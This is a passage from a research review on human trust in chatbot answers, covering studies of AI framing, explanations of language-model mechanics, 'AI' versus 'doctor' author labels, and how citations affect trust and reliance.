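*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), a later experiment, found that participants relied less on an AI when they were told about values it might have before they wrote with its help. Believing that a chatbot means well gives readers a reason to think it sincere, but hearing that it has values may make them wonder whether they agree with those values. Mentioning values might have given P26, the participant in Shi and colleagues' study who had no motive to suspect, something to question.

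But relying on an AI's writing is different from believing what it says. People can reject a sentence because it doesn't sound like them while accepting every fact in it. So the result may not apply when a user asks for Claude Shannon's birthday and doesn't care about the wording.

Other researchers have varied how human the system seems without telling people anything about its motives. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that either displayed only text or also spoke. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated that comparison with 1,530 adults and also varied whether the system called itself "I" or "The system". It found differences between generations, so an average across all ages could hide an effect that is stronger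 in some groups.

### Does explaining the mechanism correct the picture?

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether people who watched the machine video understood next-word prediction afterwards. If people don't understand an explanation, it can't change how much they rely on the machine by correcting their picture of it. Two studies that did test people's knowledge found no clear sign that explanations work.

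Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, gave 605 American adults an interactive tutorial on one of four AI topics, the same material as a PDF, or neither. The tutorial on language models let people hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model would put in the gap, and watch the list change as they edited the rest of the sentence. Average scores rose from the first test to the second on fairness, diversity and data representation, but fell on language models in all three groups, although the drop in the group given neither was small enough to be chance.

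Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive than topics like fairness. A simpler explanation is that the two tests used different questions. People who got no fairness tutorial still improved from 39% to 75% on fairness, and they can hardly have learned that much just from taking the first test. The second set of fairness questions was probably easier, and the second set of language-model questions may have been harder.

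The questions also didn't cover how a model produces text. One set was about a program for summarising scientific papers that its developer withdrew after three days, and the other was about a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a court document. Participants had to identify risks and suitable uses, which they could have done well while believing that ChatGPT had looked up the wrong court cases. On the second test, people scored 66% after the interactive tutorial, 68% after the PDF and 63% after neither, so the tutorials made little difference to these scores.

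A lesson may make people more confident in their picture of the machine without making that picture more accurate. Participants who used the interactive tutorial on language models rated their own AI literacy at 3.77 out of 5 afterwards, up from 3.56. In Chen and colleagues' first study, people who had watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings of the models' mental capacities than people who had watched nothing.

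In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked about the mechanism itself. They randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to learn from one of two websites. One was *Transformer Explainer* (2024), which runs GPT-2, a small early language model, in the browser and draws the steps from the user's text to the probabilities for the next token. In an early test of that site, 74% of 145 people preferred it to a blog post.

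The other website, PatchLens, lets people see and change what happens inside much larger models. When a user types "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model answers "Rome", and the site displays a grid of words that approximate the model's internal state at each stage of processing. The user can drag one cell from the grid for a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum grid, and the answer changes to "Paris". This is a good demonstration that the model calculates its answer, because the user has changed it without editing any record about the Colosseum.

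After the lesson, the PatchLens group answered 7.4 of 13 questions correctly on average, and the Transformer Explainer group answered 8.7. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.8 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.3 in favour of PatchLens, so the comparison was inconclusive. Lincroft and colleagues also had no test before the lesson and no group that went without the lesson, so even a clear difference would have shown only that one website taught more than the other, not that either had corrected anyone's picture of the machine.

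One question tested almost directly whether participants pictured the model as a database. It described a chatbot with no web access that gives a correct answer, and asked what the model had done. The correct option was that the model had generated the answer from patterns and looked nothing up. The wrong options were that it had retrieved a value from an internal database, returned the answer stored with the most similar question, or applied memorised facts and rules. This topic was among the PatchLens group's weakest, and the Transformer Explainer group did better on it, but the PatchLens group did slightly better on the questions about next-word prediction in general.

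These results fit what Degachi and colleagues saw in interviews, where people could describe language models in general but struggled to explain a particular answer. The results are very uncertain because they depend on one question and about 30 people per group. The option about memorised facts is also partly defensible, since a model's weights retain many facts in compressed form. Someone who chose it may have had a better picture of the model than someone who chose the database option.

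The PatchLens group rated their own ability to explain these ideas at 3.45 out of 5, slightly above the other group's 3.30, although their test scores were lower. They gave themselves similar ratings on every subject, including the ones they did badly on.

PatchLens may have been better than Transformer Explainer at getting people to run their own experiments. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of Transformer Explainer's 29. One PatchLens lesson had the model complete a sentence about a favourite colour that the user had supposedly mentioned earlier, to show that the model could use only the text it was given. Participants made up their own versions, and one asked for their mother's name, claiming to have mentioned it the day before. Tests like this could challenge the database picture more directly than a diagram, because people see the model supply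 an answer it had no way to look up.

### Does an explanation change what people accept?

Someone who understands how a chatbot generates text may still not know which of its answers to reject. Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which people received a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and its limitations. The lesson did not reduce how often they adopted incorrect recommendations, but it did make them ignore correct ones more often. This could be because next-word prediction produces both true and false sentences, so knowing about it gives people a reason to doubt every answer without helping them tell which ones are wrong.

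Similarly, explaining an AI's individual decisions is not enough to reduce overreliance, according to the summary of earlier research in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. Researchers have therefore tried other approaches, such as having people make a decision before they see the AI's.

Teaching people what to do with an answer may work better than teaching them how a model produced it. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), tested an AI literacy workshop with students working on a science task. According to Lincroft and colleagues, the two-hour workshop improved how students reworded their questions and how accurately they judged the replies. They also cite Vu and colleagues, who found that "inoculation" training, which warns people in advance about misleading content, led students to verify more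 of what ChatGPT told them.

These studies don't prove that practice works better than explanation, because they differed in their tasks and what they measured. A two-hour workshop also gives students more time to learn than a short lesson does. Still, Lincroft and colleagues give a good reason to think that knowledge of the mechanism may fade, because after the lesson people go back to a chat window that shows none of it. But someone who has learned to check dates can practise on the next date the chatbot gives them.

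### Changing only where people think an answer came from

Researchers could test Mishra's worry directly by giving everyone the same answer and varying only whether people are told that the system retrieved it, recalled it from training or generated it. The researchers would then compare the weight of advice in each group. A search of recent preprints found no such experiment.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) came fairly close to testing this. Participants saw two responses to the same question, said which they trusted more, and then saw both again with an added explanation. Naming the sources increased trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. However, participants learned what the sources were as well as that there were some, and a familiar source can be persuasive in itself. The study also recorded judgements of trust, not how far people moved from an earlier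 estimate.

A better test could use questions whose numerical answers people can estimate but rarely know, such as the height of a little-known tower. Participants would estimate the answer, see the system's figure with one of the lines below, and then give a final estimate.

| Group | Line shown with the figure |
|---|---|
| Retrieved | The system found this figure in a document it opened after you asked. |
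| Recalled | The system opened no document. It recalled this figure from its training. |
| Generated | The system opened no document. It generated this figure from patterns it learned in training. |
| No statement | None |

The "recalled" and "generated" lines describe the same process, since the figure comes from the model's weights in both cases. Any difference between those two groups would therefore come from the wording. To measure the effect of the stated origin, researchers would compare both groups with the people who read that the system had opened a document.

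The group that saw no statement would show what people assume when the screen doesn't tell them where a figure came from. Suppose the average weight of advice was 0.6 for people told that the system had retrieved the figure and 0.4 for those told it had recalled or generated it. If the group told nothing also averaged 0.6, that would suggest that people normally treat a chatbot's answer as if it had been looked up, whatever they say in a poll. If it averaged 0.4, the picture of a chatbot as a database would seem to have little influence on how people use its answers.

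The researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by asking a system each question twice, once with search and once without, and keeping only the questions on which it gave the same figure both times. Each label would then truthfully describe one of the two runs. They would need to include some questions that both runs got wrong, because relying more on a retrieved figure helps only when the figure is right. The answers should have no links, and the label should not compare an AI with a human author, since either could have its own effect on people.

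Participants could also estimate how many of 100 such answers would be correct. The researchers could then tell half of them the real number, which would be the same for every group because all groups would get the same questions. If the gap between "retrieved" and "generated" disappeared among people who knew the number, the stated origin had mattered only as a clue to reliability. If the gap remained, people would be favoring retrieval for some other reason, perhaps because they could in principle find the document and check it.

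The experiment would have to be large. If the weight of advice varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.3 and each person answered one question, researchers would need about 565 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. With 150 per group, roughly what Chen and colleagues had, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.1 or more. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number of people needed.

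## Does an answer count for less when it is labelled as coming from AI?

Researchers have rarely told people how a chatbot produced an answer, but they have often shown people the same text with different author labels. If readers believe a paragraph about heartburn less when it is labelled "AI" than when it is labelled "doctor", the label must be responsible, because nothing else changed. These experiments measure how much less, if at all, people value an answer when it is attributed to a machine rather than a person. They don't show what people think happens inside a chatbot.

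### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

The question is older than chatbots, and its two best-known answers seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on the future predictions of either a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster. People who had already seen the algorithm make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers attributed this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

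Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a number from an image and predicting which songs would be popular. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The researchers also found that experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made the forecasters less accurate.

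Both results can be true, since Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion in people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made language model advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. However, the advisers held live conversations, so they differed in what they said as well as in whether they were human.

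The older experiments are an imperfect guide to chatbots because the algorithms in them typically gave only a forecast or a number. A chatbot also gives reasons, and readers who can judge those reasons have less need to know who wrote them.

### The same medical advice from a doctor or an AI

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, prepared four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the replies, and a physician edited and checked them. All 1,050 participants in the first study read the same exchanges, but the researchers told a third of them that a physician had replied, a third that an AI had, and a third that a physician had worked with an AI.

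Participants found replies labelled as a physician's more reliable and more empathetic than those labelled as an AI's, but no easier to understand. The difference in reliability was 0.28 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.43), which means that a randomly chosen person who saw the physician label would give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 58% of the time. Replies labelled as coming from an AI and a physician together scored no better than those labelled as coming from an AI alone.

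The second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, found similar gaps. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought an AI had been involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. The researchers then measured behaviour by offering everyone a fictitious link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. In the physician group, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the combined group, differences that could easily be due to chance.

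If the AI label had reduced link-saving as strongly as it reduced people's stated willingness to follow the advice, only about 12% of the AI group would have saved the link. The results are hard to reconcile with an effect that large, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Saving the link is also weak evidence of reliance, since someone may be curious about a chatbot and still ignore its advice on colonoscopies.

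Reis and colleagues call the lower ratings an anti-AI bias. But who wrote a reply can be a fair clue to its reliability, so rating replies labelled as AI less reliable is a mistake only if people underestimate how often chatbots are right compared with doctors. Every reply in the study was sound, so the study couldn't test whether an AI label would help people reject bad advice.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) included bad advice in their study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online medical service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and 56% fell into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy one. When 98 people tried to tell the AI's answers from the doctors', they were right about half the time.

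Another 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, their trust averaged 4.26 for the AI's accurate answers, 4.06 for its less accurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors'. Only the accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors'. Writing quality may have contributed to the difference. One doctor's reply about taping fingers contained several spelling mistakes, including "circulaiton", while the AI's reply to the same question was tidily written.

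In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to be told that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect on most ratings, but the "doctor" label raised trust in the AI's accurate answers. It had no clear effect on trust in the less accurate ones, though with about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. All these results are ratings by people imagining themselves as patients.

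*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), a laboratory study of 40 people, varied both who wrote the text and who the label said wrote it. Participants trusted text from a language model more than text from human professionals, whatever the label, but they also trusted text more when the label named a human professional. This would explain why readers can favour a chatbot's answers over doctors' when they don't know who wrote them, and why that preference can weaken when they do.

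### Doubting the author but accepting the advice

People can think less of an author without thinking less of the advice. Böhm, Jörling and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,308 Americans (*People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, 2023). In the first, 1,003 people read advice on a societal problem, such as preparing for pandemics, from either ChatGPT or a human expert. Half were told the source.

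Readers who didn't know the author rated the AI and the experts almost equally competent, at 5.35 and 5.32 out of 7. Naming the author lowered the AI's score to 4.95, while the experts scored 5.47, a gap of about 0.46 standard deviations. But naming the author made no meaningful difference to how people rated the advice or whether they would share it. Böhm and colleagues based this finding on equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen minimum.

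Two further experiments, with 501 and 800 people, found the same pattern for ChatGPT's advice on personal goals such as saving money. Naming the AI had no significant effect on whether people intended to follow the advice, but this time a small effect remained possible. One sentence in the paper says that people in the groups told who wrote the advice rated it without knowing the author. This conflicts with the rest of the design, and the sentence was probably meant to describe the other groups. If it were correct, the finding about the advice would be trivial, because nobody would have known the author when rating it.

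People often have to choose an adviser before they can judge the advice. In the fourth experiment, 1,004 people rated two unsigned answers about fake news and on average preferred the AI's to the human expert's (5.42 against 5.01). Half then learned who had written each answer, and everyone chose either the AI or the expert to advise them on a new topic. Of those who had learned who wrote the answers, 32% chose the AI, compared with 23% of those who had not. Learning that they had liked an AI's answer made people more willing to consult one, but about two-thirds still chose the expert.

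In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured how far people changed their minds. They gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after reading the message.

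Policy support rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 larger. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the rise by only 0.11 points. So the message kept most of its influence under an AI label, and may have kept all of it. A change in support comes closer than a trust rating to measuring how much weight people give a message as evidence, though their support for a policy also depends on their values.

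### Did readers notice the label?

König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, tested a label like those on ordinary websites. They had 774 Germans read a short text by ChatGPT about nutrition. For about half, a note below the text said that ChatGPT, "an artificial intelligence", had written it. Trust averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The differences in interest, understanding and willingness to act on the text were even smaller.

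Most people who received the note missed it. Only 41.5% remembered that the text had named a source, and 35% could say that the source was an AI. Even those who noticed the note didn't trust the text significantly less, although they were less willing to share it than those who hadn't (3.34 against 3.83). But they also tended to be better educated and to know more about nutrition, so the note may not explain the difference.

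Participants also wrote a message telling a friend what they had read, and only 17 of 569 messages mentioned AI. About half the participants hadn't yet learned that an AI was involved, but the low number still suggests that people seldom mention the label when they pass on the information.

This helps explain why Reis and colleagues found a larger effect. Their second study excluded the 137 people who couldn't correctly name the stated author at the end, so its result describes people who had taken in the label. König and colleagues' result is a better guide to how a small note affects a whole audience.

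### What is the AI compared with?

Whether an AI label makes an answer count for less depends on what the labelled answer is compared with, and researchers have used different comparisons. Reis and colleagues had no group without a label, so we can't tell whether "AI" lowered the ratings or "physician" raised them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), where people judged arguments in comments, average trust was 3.69 for a human commenter, 2.93 for an AI and 2.83 with no label, so naming a human raised trust and naming an AI didn't lower it. Böhm and colleagues found that naming the AI lowered its competence rating, while naming the human made no clear difference.

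Part of the reason may be that readers guess who wrote an unlabelled message. When Gallegos and colleagues showed participants a message without a label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. An AI label should matter less to readers who already suspect an AI than to those who had assumed a person.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. The AI label can also lower ratings when the comparison is with an ordinary person. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people read the same advice from ChatGPT, but some thought another online worker had written it. Those who knew it came from ChatGPT rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were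 less inclined to recommend following it.

Some of the penalty may have little to do with whether the answer is right. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1,276 adults rated a doctor less competent if the doctor used AI for diagnosis or treatment, or even just for administration. Doctors who used it only for administration scored 3.71 for competence, against 3.85 when AI wasn't mentioned, and people's willingness to make an appointment with them fell from 3.61 to 3.32. Using AI for paperwork is little evidence of a poor diagnosis, so people may have been reacting to what they thought it revealed about the doctor.

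Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested whether the penalty grows with the stakes. They had 1,502 Americans read advice on whether to eat eggs when trying to lower cholesterol and on whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The adviser was a nurse, ChatGPT or a specialised "AI nurse". Participants rated the nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13, and the gap was not clearly larger for chest discomfort than for eggs.

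The stakes did affect how harshly people rated counterintuitive advice. It scored lower than intuitive advice by 0.20 points when the topic was eggs and by 0.48 points when it was chest discomfort, with no clear difference between the nurse and the machines. All the advice was accurate, so people marked down correct answers because they were unexpected, as some of Degachi and colleagues' participants had done with a chatbot's replies.

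### Ratings and choices

People's opinions of an adviser can be a poor guide to what they do with the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. People were told which kind of adviser they would have, but only 64% of those talking to a human believed it.

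Participants rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. But those who had talked to ChatGPT pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, and none of these differences was significant. The text also varied in this study. ChatGPT wrote 525 words per conversation and the human advisers wrote 64.5, so its better ratings may reflect the effort in its answers more than its identity as an AI.

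People may have given the two advisers different weight even though the pledges were similar. When advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. Two advisers who recommend the same thing can produce the same decision even if people listen to only one of them. To compare their influence, researchers would need to measure how much weight people give advice that differs from what they would have done anyway.

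None of these experiments with text from language models both changed only the author's name and paid people for correct answers. Such a test would also need to include wrong answers, to show whether an AI label helps people judge which answers to rely on or only makes them rely on answers less.

### Labels that name an institution or training data

Companies can also attach a more reassuring label, such as "based on guidance from a health service". This label is less informative than it seems, because "based on" could refer to a document the system opened, material its developers used in training, or an arrangement with the health service.

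| How the reader takes the label | What the reader believes | How the belief could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The system found the guidance and answered from it | The system opened no document, or opened an outdated one |
| Endorsement | The health service approves of the chatbot or the answer | The health service has never seen either |
| A speaker's credentials | Training on the guidance made the chatbot competent | The weights retained too little of the guidance |

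Landrum and colleagues came closest to testing the third reading. They described the AI nurse as a custom-trained system that used medical data to simulate a health professional, and ChatGPT as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use. If people treated training data as a qualification, the AI nurse should have scored higher than ChatGPT on competence. Instead, it scored 4.82 out of 7, against 4.88 for ChatGPT and 5.60 for the human nurse.

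This is some evidence that medical training data don't impress people much, but the two descriptions differed in other ways. ChatGPT had a familiar name, while the AI nurse had a job title that people may have found presumptuous. Each participant also saw only one adviser, so nobody could compare a specialised system with a general one. People who were more sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), with no such pattern for ChatGPT. They may have liked the idea of getting medical knowledge from a source other than a doctor, though the researchers planned this analysis only as exploratory.

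In Reis and colleagues' second study, participants who saw the combined label read that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's reply, which is a stronger guarantee than most institutions would give. They still rated the reply as less reliable than one from a doctor alone. A health service's endorsement might therefore add less to a chatbot's credibility than its developers hope, although an institution's name could affect people differently from an anonymous doctor's.

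When people describe the health chatbots they would trust, they ask for more than one of these things. Older adults in the design workshops reported in *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults* wanted a chatbot to search official websites, such as that of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. They also wanted an institution such as the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre, to develop the chatbot under its own name. They considered well-known clinics less politicised than government agencies, so a government label might put some people off. Participants in *AI-Enhanced Conversational Agents for Personalized Asthma Support in People With Asthma* wanted endorsement from their family doctor or an asthma charity, but not from a company.

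People who already picture a chatbot looking things up may naturally assume that its answer was retrieved. One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". An institution's name may give the same impression without a link. König and colleagues suggest that some readers distinguish between who wrote a text and where its information came from. Such readers might take "written by ChatGPT" to mean only that ChatGPT had put someone else's facts into words, which would be another reason for the note's small effect.

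None of these studies asked people what "based on guidance from a health service" meant to them. Researchers could show everyone the same answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller, with that label, and ask whether the system had opened the guidance, whether the health service had approved the answer, and how the system had been prepared to give it. They could then reveal that the dose was wrong and ask who was at fault. People who thought the system had opened the guidance might ask to see the page, those who thought the health service had approved the answer might complain to the service, and those who had relied on the chatbot's credentials might conclude that it had been poorly trained.

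## Do citations make people believe an answer more?

Many chatbots now put numbered links beside their sentences. Unlike the label "AI", which applies to everything a chatbot writes, links can vary between answers, so they could help people decide which answers to accept. But they can help only if right and wrong answers have links at different rates, or if people learn something from the linked pages.

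### What a link should be worth

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. If it adds links to 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, links appear on 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Of those 90 answers with links, 80% are right, the same share as among all 100, so seeing a link should not change someone's confidence in an answer.

If 80 of 100 answers are right, and links accompany 90% of the right answers but only 45% of the wrong ones, then 72 right answers and 9 wrong ones have links. Seeing a link should therefore raise a reader's confidence from 80% to about 89% (72 out of 81). A missing link should change it more, lowering it to about 42%, because only 8 of the 19 answers without links are right.

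Links can also indicate that an answer is more likely to be wrong. If a system searches mainly when a question is hard, as the models in Amani and colleagues' tests seemed to do, its wrong answers might include links more often than its right ones, for example 90% of the time compared with 60%.

| Share of right answers with links | Share of wrong answers with links | Confidence on seeing a link | Confidence on seeing none |
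|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 45% | 89% | 42% |
| 60% | 90% | 73% | 94% |

The general rule, for a prior confidence p, a share a of right answers with links and a share b of wrong answers with links, is

confidence on seeing a link = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

These figures apply to people who see a link but don't open it. So an experiment should look at both how much seeing a link changes people's trust in an answer and whether the sources change which answers they accept. An average trust rating measures only the first.

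### Links attached to finished answers

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 study in which 303 people each typed ten questions of their choice into a website built for the study and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the website cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one citation or five. Each citation appeared as a number, and hovering over it showed the web address.

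The website added all the links after the answer was finished, by sending the answer to Google and taking the top one or five results. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, it replaced these results with links it had found for other participants' questions, so the links were unrelated to the answer.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was clearly higher with citations than without, but five were not clearly better than one. The gains were modest, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones.

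By the arithmetic above, seeing a link should not by itself have raised trust, because the website attached links to every answer in these groups, right or wrong. Participants had no way to know this. They may have been following a habit that works elsewhere, since a person who cites a source has usually had to find it before writing the sentence.

The researchers' results support a weaker claim than their abstract, which says the gain in trust held even when the citations were random. By the two adjusted figures, trust was only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, and the researchers don't report a test of that difference across all the answers. They did test the answers where people checked random citations by moving the mouse over them. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance (p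 = 0.38). Random citations may still raise trust among people who never look at them.

Even the 0.27-point gap in trust between answers with valid and random citations is hard to explain. People checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77%), and until they did, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one. If checking explained the whole gap, the checked random answers would have had to lose well over two points each, but they averaged less than one point below the others. Trust also didn't fall on later questions after someone had checked a random citation.

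Part of the gap may reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups. The researchers analysed about 3,000 ratings as if they were independent, although each person gave about ten. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be almost twice the reported ones. The gain from valid citations would probably still be statistically significant after that correction, but the penalty for random ones would not.

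Ding and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that links make people rate answers as more trustworthy. But they did not record whether GPT-4's answers were correct, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

### Google's answers with and without references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect on a much larger sample. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults read replies generated by Google's search engine to nine questions, such as whether immigration takes jobs from citizens and how often adults need vaccines. One group of 814 saw only the text, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Participants rated each reply on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, which the researchers averaged into a trust score from 1 to 7. They also said how willing they would be to share the reply with a friend.

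References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121, both less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In the main analysis, these effects look almost certain. The researchers also ran a stricter test, shuffling the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce differences this large. This gave p-values of 0.03 for trust and 0.044 for sharing. References probably raise trust a little, but the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests.

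An AI label had an effect of roughly the same size. People in another group, who saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result, were 0.141 points more willing to share it than those who knew AI had written it. Their trust was only 0.043 points higher, which was not statistically significant under the stricter test.

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are broken or invented. They tested this by replacing one reference in the replies to seven of the nine questions, using a broken link in five replies and a link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant saw three of the altered replies. Trust was 0.021 points lower with the bad link, which could be chance.

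The researchers altered only one link per reply and left the text unchanged, and nobody could tell that the link was broken without clicking on it. The result shows that people seldom notice or mind one bad link. It is much weaker evidence that an answer with only bad links would be as persuasive as one with good links.

The researchers left two questions out of that comparison because Google's replies to them were wrong. The reply about government policies to fight inflation included policies for fighting *deflation*, such as raising spending and cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. People still trusted this reply more when it came with references, and it was one of only three replies out of nine where references clearly had that effect. The reply about vaccines misreported the age range in the article it cited, and references had no clear effect on trust in it. Two replies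 are too few to show how references affect belief in errors generally.

The effect also varied between people. References raised trust more among those without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology.

### Choosing between two answers

In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analysed people's choices between two answers rather than trust ratings of single answers. On a public website, people typed a question, received replies from two unnamed systems with web search, and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries.

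The researchers fitted a model that predicts votes from which systems wrote the replies and how the replies differed. Replies with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209. A reply that was one standard unit ahead on citations, and otherwise equal, would win about 55% of the votes. Length had a stronger effect, with a coefficient of 0.334, so the same lead in length would win about 58%.

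Miroyan and colleagues then examined about 800 conversations more closely, using a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Users appeared to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 for the number of each. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

The researchers describe these results as correlations, and users may have been voting for detail rather than for links. A reply that makes more separate factual claims will tend to have more citations of every kind, including irrelevant ones. Someone can also prefer a reply with links because it offers more to read, without believing it more than the other.

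To separate the effect of the links from that of the content, researchers on the same project ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, hid the citations, and let users of a general chatbot site vote between the two versions. The version with search won 143 votes and the version without won 156, with 245 ties. On requests to look up a fact, however, users clearly favoured the version with search, so they could tell that its replies were better, or at least more specific, even without seeing links.

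*SciArena* is a similar site where researchers vote on answers to questions about the scientific literature in their own fields. The number of citations affected their votes less than it did in Search Arena, and they clearly preferred citations that supported the text, according to *SciArena* (2025). In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, cast by 102 researchers. Both answers in each pair drew on the same retrieved documents, which makes the comparison fairer than one between systems that had searched separately.

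A reply's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points when the variety of sources it cited increased by one standard deviation, and fell by 3.5 points when its total number of citations did. The analysis held each factor constant while varying the other, so the drop mostly reflects replies that cited the same papers again, which experts seem to find tiresome. The pattern was the same in a smaller set of 169 choices by PhD-level judges, who also marked replies down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list.

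The experts could inspect the cited papers and often knew the field, so they were better placed than most users to tell useful citations from those that only made an answer look better supported. The two sets of votes are therefore compatible. The votes also matter beyond the websites because companies use preferences like these to train models. Hou and colleagues found that four language models acting as judges favoured varied citations even more strongly than people did, by 5 to 8 points, although the models could not open any of the sources. If training on such judgements leads a model to add links to right and wrong answers alike, links will be weaker evidence.

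### Right answers and wrong ones

Unlike these studies, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether links change which answers people accept. It reported the results for right and wrong answers separately.

In an initial think-aloud study, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they agreed in 9 of 13. ChatGPT supplied sources in only 17 of the 48 attempts. Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up requests, including asking for sources, and received sources 30 times.

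Across both rounds, participants found the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until checking a source exposed the error. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer.

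Few of Degachi and colleagues' participants took citations as a sign of where an answer had come from. One who did, P16, thought a citation implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source".

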